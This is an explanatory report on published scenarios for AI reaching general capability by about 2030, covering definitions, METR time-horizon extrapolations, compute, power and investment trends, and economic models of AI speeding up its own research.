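# Scenarios for the path from narrow to general AI by a set date, and their economic and social consequences

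## What a dated scenario for general AI contains

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) usually means AI that could match people at most paid work. There is no agreed test for it, and experts differ by decades over when it will arrive. Still, since late 2023, governments, economists and forecasting groups have published scenarios in which they suppose that AI reaches some level by a set year, most often 2030, and work out what would follow for growth, wages, jobs and politics. They do this for practical reasons. A finance ministry, for example, has to plan for 2030 even if nobody can tell it what AI will be able to do that year.

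Two dated scenarios can look like rival predictions when they only use different definitions of general AI, or when one was never meant as a prediction. This section therefore defines its terms first.

### From narrow to general AI

A narrow AI system performs well on one task or a few related tasks, such as turning speech into text or spotting tumours on scans. A multimodal system handles several kinds of input or output, as the leading chatbots already do. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) lists the combination of text, image, audio and video in one system among the changes since 2023.

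A multimodal system may read a chart, listen to a question and answer it aloud, yet still lose track of a month-long project, so being multimodal does not make a system halfway general. In the OECD paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) grade AI on nine separate abilities, including language, vision, social interaction, memory, physical manipulation and metacognition (a system's capacity to monitor its own thinking). On evidence up to October 2025, they judged that people were still ahead of AI in metacognition, continual learning and physical tasks.

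For the purposes of most of these exercises, general AI is a system that matches people across most economically valuable work. This is close to the wording of OpenAI's founding charter. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, adopts nearly the same definition but points out its weakness, which is that it leaves open which tasks qualify and how much "most" is.

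The economist Anton Korinek (2023) sets a higher bar in *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, defining AGI as AI that can understand, learn and perform "any intellectual task a human being can perform". Suppose that in 2030 an AI system does nine-tenths of office work as well as people do, but fails at the last tenth. It would arguably count as general AI under the charter's wording, but not under Korinek's. The difference matters for wages, because workers could still move into the last tenth. Korinek's AGI scenarios go further than his definition, to a point where AI can perform all human work tasks and labour loses its value.

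*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) gives a third definition in a footnote, where AGI means AI that performs tasks, and bundles of tasks, better than the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar workers whose jobs are not very physical. This is a higher standard than matching a typical worker, and it mostly does not require advances in robotics.

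A year quoted for general AI is incomplete without its definition, because the wording can move the date by more than most arguments about technology do. In one 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the one for "high-level machine intelligence". The RAND report by Sarma and colleagues defines the latter term in two ways but gives the same survey date for both. Its summary describes machines that outperform people at every task, while later chapters describe machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Large language models drafted most of the report and the researchers revised it, which may or may not explain the mismatch.

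### Scenario, forecast and target date

A scenario is a coherent account of what could happen under stated assumptions, whereas a forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is. The need for coherence rules out some scenarios even when no probabilities are assigned. When the Government Office for Science built its first set in 2023, it took five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the inconsistent combinations, which left 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The vote therefore does not indicate which of the five is most likely.

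Some authors decline to give probabilities on principle. The Government Office for Science argues that more data and calculation do not resolve deep uncertainty, and that the purpose of a scenario is to test policies against it. Sarma and colleagues compare this to defence planning, where planners prepare for contingencies without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They add that knowing only that an event has a 20 percent chance does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a given action would change that chance. But preparation takes money, and an official given five unweighted scenarios will probably weight them anyway, by treating them as equally likely or by treating the middle one as the forecast.

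Between the scenario and the plain forecast lies the conditional forecast, a prediction of some outcome on the assumption that a given scenario comes true. Karger and colleagues collected both kinds. They asked economists, AI experts, highly accurate forecasters and members of the public for their overall expectations, then for the same quantities under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and then for the probability of each pace. For an average, the pieces fit together as

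E[Y] = p(slow) · E[Y | slow] + p(moderate) · E[Y | moderate] + p(rapid) · E[Y | rapid],

where Y is, for instance, annual GDP growth. The economists gave the rapid case a probability of 14 percent on average. At that weight, a whole extra percentage point of growth in the rapid case lifts the overall expectation by only 0.14 points. That is how the median economist could expect 2.5 percent growth overall for the years to 2030 and 3.3 percent if progress is rapid, without contradiction. (The published figures are medians across respondents, so they do not add up exactly as averages would.)

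The study's figure of around 10 million jobs lost to AI by 2050 applies only to the rapid scenario, a condition that is easily overlooked. In their overall forecasts, respondents expected small declines in labour force participation, in line with an ageing population.

Probabilities aside, the exercises differ in what they hold fixed. Write C(t) for the capability of the best AI system in year t, and C* for the level that counts as general AI. A scenario planner holds the year at 2030 and tries out several values of C(2030). A timeline forecaster holds the level at C* and looks for T, the first year in which capability reaches it. If capability never falls back, the two approaches meet in an identity:

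P(T ≤ 2030) = P(C(2030) ≥ C*).

Someone who gives general AI a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2030 gives a combined 10 percent to all the 2030 scenarios at or above that level. The notation simplifies a little by treating capability as one number, since real systems are strong in some domains and weak in others. Karger and colleagues therefore had to ask respondents which scenario fitted best on balance.

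Fixing the year helps planners because budgets and training programmes have dates. The Government Office for Science adds that accounts of individual models quickly go out of date, so it describes outcomes by 2030 instead. A scenario with a fixed year can also list what the systems do by then, which lets people debate whether it will come true without first agreeing on what counts as AGI. In the Karger study's slow case, AI handles half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate case, it can handle almost all of those that would take five days.

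A scenario with a set end date leaves out what happens afterwards, which a planner may also need to know. A slow scenario for 2030 may follow the same path as a fast one for 2033 but stop at an earlier point. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) report that almost all of the divergence between their three scenarios comes after 2027, so the three would have looked nearly identical if they had ended that year. They end at 2030 largely because the model leaves out rapid advances in robotics, which would matter more in later years.

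### The chain from inputs to politics

Every scenario of this kind follows, explicitly or implicitly, the same causal chain: inputs, capability, diffusion, output and jobs, and finally social and political effects. The review of a commercial contract illustrates how these links connect.

The inputs are computing power, data and better algorithms, along with the money and electricity to supply them. Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, such as finding the clauses in a contract that a competent lawyer would find. Diffusion is the spread of that capability into use, measured in this example by the share of contracts that firms review with AI. Output and jobs also depend on whether the system does the review alone (automation) or makes the lawyer faster (augmentation), whether cheaper reviews lead clients to order more of them, and whether lawyers with less to do soon find other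 work. The last part of the scenario covers who receives the income, what the state taxes, and how voters respond.

Economists have reason to keep these links separate. Korinek and colleagues define a scenario as a path for five quantities: the amount of work AI affects, its diffusion across that work, the gain per task, the share of AI use that automates work, and the number of new tasks for people per automated task. Their model has two more numbers, for how hard it is to change jobs and how slowly wages adjust. Only the first of the seven is mainly about what AI can do. Similarly, the Government Office for Science counted job losses as part of adoption in its 2023 scenarios, but after peer review it made them a separate uncertainty in 2026, to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with how that use affects employment.

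Studies draw the line between capability and diffusion in different places. Karger and colleagues told respondents that their scenarios described capability and that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay real use. But they also counted a capability as achieved only when an AI system could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. A laboratory that reports success on a test may have met neither condition. A system that does a job very well half the time, at great expense, could count as capable in a technical forecast but not in this survey, so an economist who compared the two would be comparing different things.

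Influence also runs in both directions. Revenue from AI in use pays for more computing power, and AI that helps with AI research may speed up the next round of progress. Labour opposition or a public backlash can slow deployment, and tighter credit can cut investment. Most scenarios leave out some of this feedback to keep the exercise manageable. The British scenarios leave out intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. Korinek and colleagues leave out political economy, financial disruption and some of the feedback between research and automation. These choices are reasonable for the purpose, but they mean that many scenarios describe large social effects without showing how anyone reacts to them.

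### Agreement on one link, disagreement on the next

Sarma and colleagues reduce the chain to three stages. The first is capability existence, when an AI system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is operational deployment, when widely used products or workflows incorporate the ability. The third is the onset of societal transformation, when AI begins to have significant, measurable effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics. They also considered a stage for inputs, such as a threshold for training computation, but kept it only as a supplementary rule of thumb because the same computation can produce systems of different ability and developers can game a threshold.

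Sarma and colleagues give the example of a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both may be right, because the computer scientist is dating the first stage and the economist the third. American manufacturing took two to four decades from the first adoption of electric power to productivity gains across the sector, so a gap of 15 years would not be unusual. But factories had to be rebuilt around electric motors, while software reaches users through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. Sarma and colleagues also raise the possibility that very capable systems would help to deploy themselves. They therefore keep the stages but warn against assuming that the gaps between them will match historical ones.

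People can also agree on the first stage and still reach very different forecasts. Suppose two analysts both expect AI to be able to do 40 percent of office tasks in 2030. One thinks firms will use it for a quarter of those tasks, and so expects AI to affect 10 percent of office tasks. The other thinks firms will use it for three-quarters of them, which gives 30 percent. Their forecasts differ even before they consider whether AI will replace workers or help them.

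There is some evidence that real disagreement looks like this. Karger and colleagues found that most of the disagreement among experts about long-run outcomes concerned what highly capable AI would do to the economy. Cunningham had argued the opposite in 2025, that forecasters mostly share the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive. A thread about the study, quoted in the economics blog Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), attributes 5.2 percent of the variance to disagreement about capability. That figure probably understates disagreement about capability somewhat, because the three scenarios are broad. If two respondents picture quite different machines under the word "rapid", their difference shows up as a dispute about economics.

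### The main exercises

The table lists six exercises that recur in this literature. *AI 2027* is a narrative by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, which Sarma and colleagues describe as tracing one specific trajectory through rapid capability gains and automated AI research. Unlike the exercises that fix a year, two of Korinek's three scenarios hold the capability level at AGI and vary the date. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Karger study with academic co-authors. The September 2026 paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, whose parent company sells AI.

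| Exercise | Published | Target date | Paths | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek | December 2023 | AGI in 5 or 20 years (about 2028 or 2043) | 3 | Each above 10% |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | 2027, the year in its title | 1 main trajectory | None that Sarma and colleagues report |
| Hobbs and colleagues (OECD) | February 2026 | 2030 | 4, with 8 variants | No |
| Karger and colleagues (Forecasting Research Institute) | March 2026 | 2030 for capability; 2030 and 2050 for the economy | 3 | Yes, from respondents |
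| Government Office for Science (UK) | June 2026 | 2030 | 5, on 3 capability trajectories | No |
| Korinek and colleagues (Anthropic Institute) | September 2026 | 2030 | 3 | No |

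## Extending today's capability trends to the target date

A scenario set in 2030 needs a way to project AI capability from present systems to that year. Most authors extend a measured trend, assuming that it stops, slows, continues or steepens. The OECD paper by Hobbs and colleagues is unusually explicit. For each of its four paths, it gives a cause, a score for each of nine abilities, and a rule for extending the trend, so a reader can redo the calculations.

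### Four paths from 2025

In the Progress Stalls scenario, the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They handle short, clearly scoped tasks in text, speech, images and video, but they need detailed prompts, sometimes present false statements as fact, and lose track during longer work. Companies keep building products with them, so use can spread even without much gain in capability. Bigger models and more training could stop helping, but a collapse in investment or hostile policy would also stall progress. Passenger aircraft speeds stalled in a similar way, climbing from 1930 to 1960 and then staying at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

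In the Progress Slows scenario, AI becomes a useful assistant for computer work that would take a person hours or days, provided someone defines the task and reviews the important decisions. Progress slows because researchers have already made the easy discoveries, each increase in scale improves capability less, and investors spend less in response. Antibiotic development slowed in a similar way after the 1960s.

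In the Progress Continues scenario, AI advances as much between 2025 and 2030 as it did between 2020 and 2025. It completes many month-long professional projects, provided they are fully digital, while people set the direction and the limits. This sustained progress is compared to Moore's law, under which chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades.

In the Progress Accelerates scenario, AI matches people on most or all cognitive abilities, pursues broad goals that it can revise, and learns on the job. Robots do complex work in many industries but mostly still lag behind people. This progress comes from a combination of more scaling, new breakthroughs and the use of AI in AI development.

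Behind these descriptions there is a calculation, which uses data from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. With a starting horizon H₀ and a constant doubling time d, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = H₀ · 2^(t/d).

For the paths that bend, Hobbs and colleagues make each doubling take q times as long as the one before, so that n doublings take

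T(n) = d · (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) months.

The value of q is 1.3 for Progress Slows, 1 for Progress Continues and 0.9 for Progress Accelerates. Progress Stalls has one more doubling and then no further growth. The projections cover seven kinds of task, all at a 50 percent success rate. The table shows five of them.

| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
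|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineering | 137 minutes | 7 months | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days | Over a month |
| Using a computer by sight | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 3 minutes | 3 hours | Over a month | Over a month |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days | Over a month |
| Simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days | Over a month |
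| Driving without intervention | 93 minutes | 20 months | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day | 1 day |

Days in this table are 24 hours long, because the calculation treats a month as 43,830 minutes. The "24 days" for software are therefore 576 hours, or a little over three months of full-time work at 40 hours a week. The accompanying description is of tasks that take a person about a month, so the calculation is considerably more optimistic than the description.

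The projected length of computer-use tasks that AI can complete ranges from three minutes to over a month, even though every projection starts from the same data. When the starting value is tiny and doubling is quick, the result depends almost entirely on the assumed growth rule. The projected task length for driving grows little even on the fastest path, because it doubles only every 20 months.

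Under the accelerating rule with q = 0.9, the doubling times add up to d/(1 − q), which is 70 months for software, so the formula gives an infinite horizon around 2031. That result should not be read literally. Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at one month because, they say, the measure breaks down beyond that, and they call the 10 percent figure "relatively arbitrary". Their accelerated scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling came 30 percent faster than the last, in 2034 if it came 3 percent faster, and in 2037 with no speed-up.

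### Which abilities must catch up

Task length indicates little about what kind of work a system can do, so the OECD paper also scores each scenario on the OECD's nine indicators, from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical translations of each scenario into numbers.

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
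| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A multimodal system combines language and vision, which were already among AI's stronger abilities in late 2024. An office worker also has to notice when a plan is failing, remember what clients have said, and get better at the job. These abilities fall under metacognition, problem solving, and learning and memory on the OECD scale.

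Memory is the clearest case. A language model can hold a large amount of text in its context window, as much as eight novels in some systems. This works like short-term memory, and the contents disappear when the session ends. Developers work around this by letting the model save notes to a database or by training it further on new data, though people usually have to start and direct that training. None of these methods lets a model learn the way a person learns a trade by practising it. On the continuing path, a mixture of them comes fairly close to that kind of learning, whereas the accelerating path assumes a breakthrough that lets systems learn continuously.

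Weak memory would also hold back other abilities. In Forgetful AI, a variant of the continuing path, memory stays at 3, and problem solving is therefore lowered from 4 to 3 and social interaction from 3 to 2. A system has to remember people to manage relationships with them, and it can't solve long problems if it forgets what it has tried.

The vision indicator is demanding because it covers messy real scenes under changing conditions, and reading a chart correctly counts for only part of the score. In the Digital-Only AI variant, vision and robotics lag together, since both depend on the physical world. Manipulation requires touch, planning and adjustment under time pressure, and robotic intelligence requires a machine to act on its own among people. Good training data is much scarcer for robots than for language models, and skills robots learn in one setting often fail in another.

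The two physical abilities do not reach 5 in any of the four main paths. All nine abilities reach 5 only in a separate AGI variant, so even Progress Accelerates falls short of general AI by that standard. It would probably qualify under the definition in the Karger survey, which is mostly about white-collar work.

### What a steady trend consumes

The Progress Continues scenario requires enormous growth in inputs every year. The computing power used to train frontier models, the most capable of their time, has more than quadrupled annually since 2010. If developers keep scaling up until 2030, they will need hundreds of billions of dollars and gigawatts of electricity, according to *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a study Google DeepMind commissioned from the research institute Epoch AI.

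An earlier study, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, estimated that the largest feasible training run at the end of the decade would use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer). That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and GPT-4 used a similar multiple of GPT-2's. At the current rate of quadrupling every year, training computation would grow 10,000-fold in 6.6 years, or by late 2029 if counted from GPT-4's release in March 2023. The estimate therefore leaves just enough room for the current trend to continue through the decade.

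Epoch expects electricity to be the first limit reached, around 2030. A training run of that size might draw 6 gigawatts, when all data centres in the United States drew about 20 at the time of the estimate. Companies also need power for experiments and for serving customers. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* puts plausible AI capacity worldwide at more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, with over 50 in the United States, up from a baseline of 5. By 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts globally, comparable to New York state's usage. Much construction remains. OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 gigawatts running at its Texas site in April 2026, and Epoch projected more than 9 by 2029.

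Investment is growing faster than in the projection the OECD cited, which had the five highest-spending American companies investing 736 billion dollars over 2025 and 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, reported nearly that sum from four companies for a single year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* includes an estimate that Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with 433 million in all of 2023. Chips have kept pace so far, and the computing power of the AI processors that Broadcom ships for Google doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

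Training computation cannot keep growing at its recent pace indefinitely. The cost of computation for a frontier training run grew by a factor of 2.8 a year from 2015 to 2024, because chip performance per dollar improved only about 30 percent a year. At that rate, a run that cost $100 million in 2024 would have a successor costing about $48 billion in 2030. Investors will pay for that only if the systems earn the money back, so the capability trend depends partly on adoption.

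Data is a less visible constraint. Developers have multiplied their training data by 2.6 each year, faster than the web grows. They can add video and audio or have models generate practice problems, though generated data works best where a computer can check the answer.

Since 2024, much of the improvement has come from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises reasoning and is rewarded for correct results. The computation used for this grew about tenfold a year from a small base. Hobbs and colleagues cite an estimate that by 2026 it would reach the total available for training, and could then grow only fourfold a year. If so, part of the recent pace of improvement came from a one-time rise in the share of training computation used for reinforcement learning.

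Better algorithms would offset some of a slowdown in hardware growth. From 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. Combined with fourfold annual growth in hardware, that makes effective computation grow roughly elevenfold a year. If hardware growth fell to twofold a year after 2030 while algorithms kept improving at the same rate, effective computation would still grow more than fivefold a year. But some analysts think the best algorithmic ideas bring gains only at large scale, in which case slower hardware growth would slow algorithmic progress too.

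Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data in 2026 and saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would greatly slow AI progress over the following 12 months. METR added that its view had changed several times during the work and that it had no confidence in this conclusion.

### A worked extrapolation from METR's time horizons

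The time horizon has become the favourite quantity for this sort of exercise, because it puts weak and strong systems on one scale. To measure it, METR first pays skilled programmers and researchers to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then has an AI system attempt the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. In simplified notation, the chance of success on a task of human length t is

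P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where h is the 50 percent horizon and b describes how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It does not mean that the AI works unattended for that long, and in fact it usually finishes several times faster than a person.

Among tasks about as long as a model's time horizon, the chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to the notes to METR's running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

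The doubling time depends on which years one includes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gives about seven months since 2019 and notes a possible acceleration from 2024. Poleg, whose chart uses METR's results up to April 2026, lists 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's enlarged task set, gives about three and a half months for models from 2024 and 2025.

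For the example, take METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it evaluated in March 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours. From there to January 2030 is 46 months. What follows is arithmetic, not a forecast:

- Doubling every 12 months: 16 × 2^(46/12) ≈ 230 hours, or six weeks of full-time work.
- Doubling every 7 months: 16 × 2^(46/7) ≈ 1,500 hours, or about nine months.
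- Doubling every 4 months: 16 × 2^(46/4) ≈ 46,000 hours, or about 23 years at 2,000 hours a year.

The result in the fastest case is 200 times the result in the slowest. An error in the doubling time compounds, so it matters much more than an error in the starting value, which multiplies the result only once.

A newer starting point confirms this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published for METR on 20 November 2026, uses much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, gives a horizon of about a work week for recent models such as GPT-6 Astra and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. This report is second-hand, but if it is right, the horizon was about 40 hours in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. With 40 months left, the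 three doubling times lead to about 400, 2,100 and 41,000 hours, so the highest figure is still about 100 times the lowest.

There are several reasons not to rely on any of these numbers. Sixteen hours was the upper limit of what METR could measure at the time, and METR warns on its tracker that values above it are unreliable. The true figure could have been well above 16 hours, because when a model passes nearly every task in a test, there is little evidence of how much harder a task it could have passed.

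A 50 percent success rate is also far below what most employers would accept. GPT-5's horizon falls from 137 minutes at 50 percent to 26 minutes at 80 percent. Fitting the formula above to those two points gives b ≈ 0.83, which would put the 99 percent horizon at about half a minute. METR does not publish 99 percent figures, since measuring them would take many more short tasks, and the curve may well be wrong at such high success rates. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reads METR's 80 percent chart as showing about four hours for Mythos Preview. Starting the example from four hours would divide every result by four.

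METR's time-horizon tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) compared other fields using more limited data and found broadly similar exponential trends but very different time horizons. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

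Even within software, there is a wide gap between test results and daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, estimated success rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Progress was quick, but the October rates imply a 50 percent horizon of perhaps two or three hours, compared with about a week on METR's test. Success also varied with the kind of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users.

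Naam goes further and calculates horizons at 80 percent success of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. He finds that estimates derived from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. Part of this gap exists because METR times people who are new to the material, while an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. Allowing for the full factor of ten would shrink the OpenAI gap to about three times. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies, which is a more serious problem for scenarios. That period is short, however, and the trend over it is as uncertain as METR's was in its early years.

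### Can the stalled path still happen?

Hobbs and colleagues considered evidence up to October 2025 and could not rule out a plateau soon afterwards. Another year of results is now available.

The broadest measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model at 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. Naam mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. By that rule, the 17-point gain equals 3.4 doublings, or one every 3.8 months. The rule comes from models that METR had already measured, so this is not independent confirmation. Epoch changed the index's statistical method in November 2026, so earlier and later values may not match exactly.

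Scores on individual tests rose more sharply. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, the hardest of which, Tier 4, were meant to remain too hard for AI for years. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best Tier 4 score rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent in September 2026. Epoch corrected and shortened the problem set between those dates, but that hardly explains such a large increase.

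ARC-AGI-3 instead tests systems on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.5 percent in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own tools for managing context. The higher score depends partly on those tools, so the lower one is the fairer comparison.

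The stalled path allowed a horizon of about four hours on software tasks in mid-2030. In spring 2026, METR's lower bound for Mythos Preview was about 16 hours, four times as long. This comparison slightly favors the newer model, because METR's enlarged test also rated GPT-5 higher, at 214 minutes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). But doubling GPT-5's new score gives only about seven hours, less than half the lower bound for Mythos Preview.

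Taken literally, the stalled scenario has already failed, because AI has advanced beyond its 2025 level. Progress could still plateau later, at a higher level, and the paper itself suggests that it could continue to 2027 and then flatten. Past data cannot rule this out. METR notes that the early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so fitting an S-curve before any slowdown appears can give wildly different ceilings from nearly the same data. A stalled scenario used in 2027 should start from current systems, which would make its consequences for jobs considerably larger.

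One variant of the stalled path, "AI as a Narrow Tool", has held up better. In it, systems improve at mathematics and coding, where a computer can check answers, but the gains do not spread to other work. The FrontierMath scores fit that pattern. The ARC-AGI-3 results count against it, although those puzzles also have definite solutions. Work without a definite solution has proved harder. In November 2026, Epoch gave six models real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it sets for employees. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, which had the highest scores on Epoch's index.

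### Is more of the same enough?

Some researchers think that no amount of scaling will turn present systems into general AI. Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, 2026). He has long objected that a system trained to predict text does not acquire a sound model of the physical world and so cannot plan well. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks generalise poorly beyond their training data and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

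The OECD paper contains a version of this case. If AI works mainly by memorising and interpolating, its vast store of knowledge could hide weak reasoning, and progress would stall once tasks required something new. Some evidence for this appeared in 2025. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed as its largest model, cost 15 times as much per unit of output as an updated GPT-4o, yet users in blind comparisons did not prefer it.

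Defenders of current methods reply that user preference is a poor test of difficult skills. Those users did not like GPT-5 more either, but it scored 99.6 percent on a competition for strong secondary-school mathematicians, compared with 42 percent for GPT-4o. Studies of models' inner workings have also found signs that models go beyond recall by forming abstract concepts and using them to make predictions. The 2026 results came from the same broad family of systems that sceptics had expected to level off.

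However, neither side's best evidence refutes the other's claim. LeCun is talking about human-level intelligence, including physical understanding, which mathematics scores do not measure. And a system could do most of an accountant's work even if robots cannot fold laundry, which may be all that an economic scenario for 2030 requires.

The more useful question for such a scenario is whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two judgment tasks from METR's November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, and did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to such work because nobody can quickly tell the model whether it was right. The two tasks were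 each measured only once, so the results show a gap but not whether it is closing. If it closes as fast as the coding trend, Progress Continues or Progress Accelerates better describes 2030. If it barely closes, a system could have a month-long horizon for programming but scores from the OECD's slower scenarios for nearly everything else.

What counts as "current methods" also matters. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, accounted for more than a tenth of the gains in algorithmic efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Reasoning by reinforcement learning arrived in 2024, just as returns from enlarging models seemed to weaken. The trend lines that forecasters extend to 2030 already include inventions like these. So even if sceptics are right that today's methods are insufficient, the trend could continue because someone invents new ones. Extending the line assumes that such inventions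 will keep arriving about as often as before, or that AI will start to produce them. METR suspects that AI is beginning to do this at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

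## Whether AI speeds up its own development

Scenarios of fast capability growth differ from steady ones mainly in assuming that AI will do much of the research that improves AI. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that it might not, because the remaining problems get harder and progress speeds up only if AI's help grows faster than the difficulty.

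### The idea-production equation

Economists describe this contest with an equation from a 1995 growth model by Charles Jones. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to reach the same capability. Let R be research effort, which includes people, AI systems doing research, and the computing power they use for experiments. Then

growth of A = ν · R^λ · A^(φ−1),

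where growth means the proportional rate per year and ν sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and it falls below 1 if researchers get in each other's way. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain takes more effort than the last.

With only human researchers, R grows as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose that AI does all the research. Algorithms that are twice as efficient let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Writing R = kA gives

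growth of A = ν · k^λ · A^(λ−(1−φ)).

The growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than 1−φ. Defining r = λ/(1−φ), progress accelerates when r is above 1 and slows when r is below 1. Each doubling of A takes

q = 2^(−(1−φ)(r−1))

times as long as the one before. Take 1−φ = 1 for simplicity. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last, and the tenth takes 29 percent as long as the first. At r = 0.7, each takes 1.23 times as long, and the tenth takes six and a half times as long as the first.

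The OECD paper's growth rules fit the same formula. If one doubling of the time horizon requires one doubling of A, the paper's accelerating path (q = 0.9) implies an r of about 1.15, and its slowing path (q = 1.3) an r of about 0.62. This range of r isn't wide given how far apart the two paths are by 2030.

At r = 1.2, the doubling times add up to 7.7 times the first one. If the first doubling took eight months, the formula would give infinite efficiency after about five years. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) call this hyperbolic growth and note that friction in finite systems usually bends such curves into an S-shape long before they reach infinity. Nobody knows when that would happen in AI research. Even if r is above 1 today, it could also fall below 1 later.

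### How large is r?

No one can observe r directly, but there is a way to estimate it from history. If A has grown at a steady rate, the gains from extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, which gives

r = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R).

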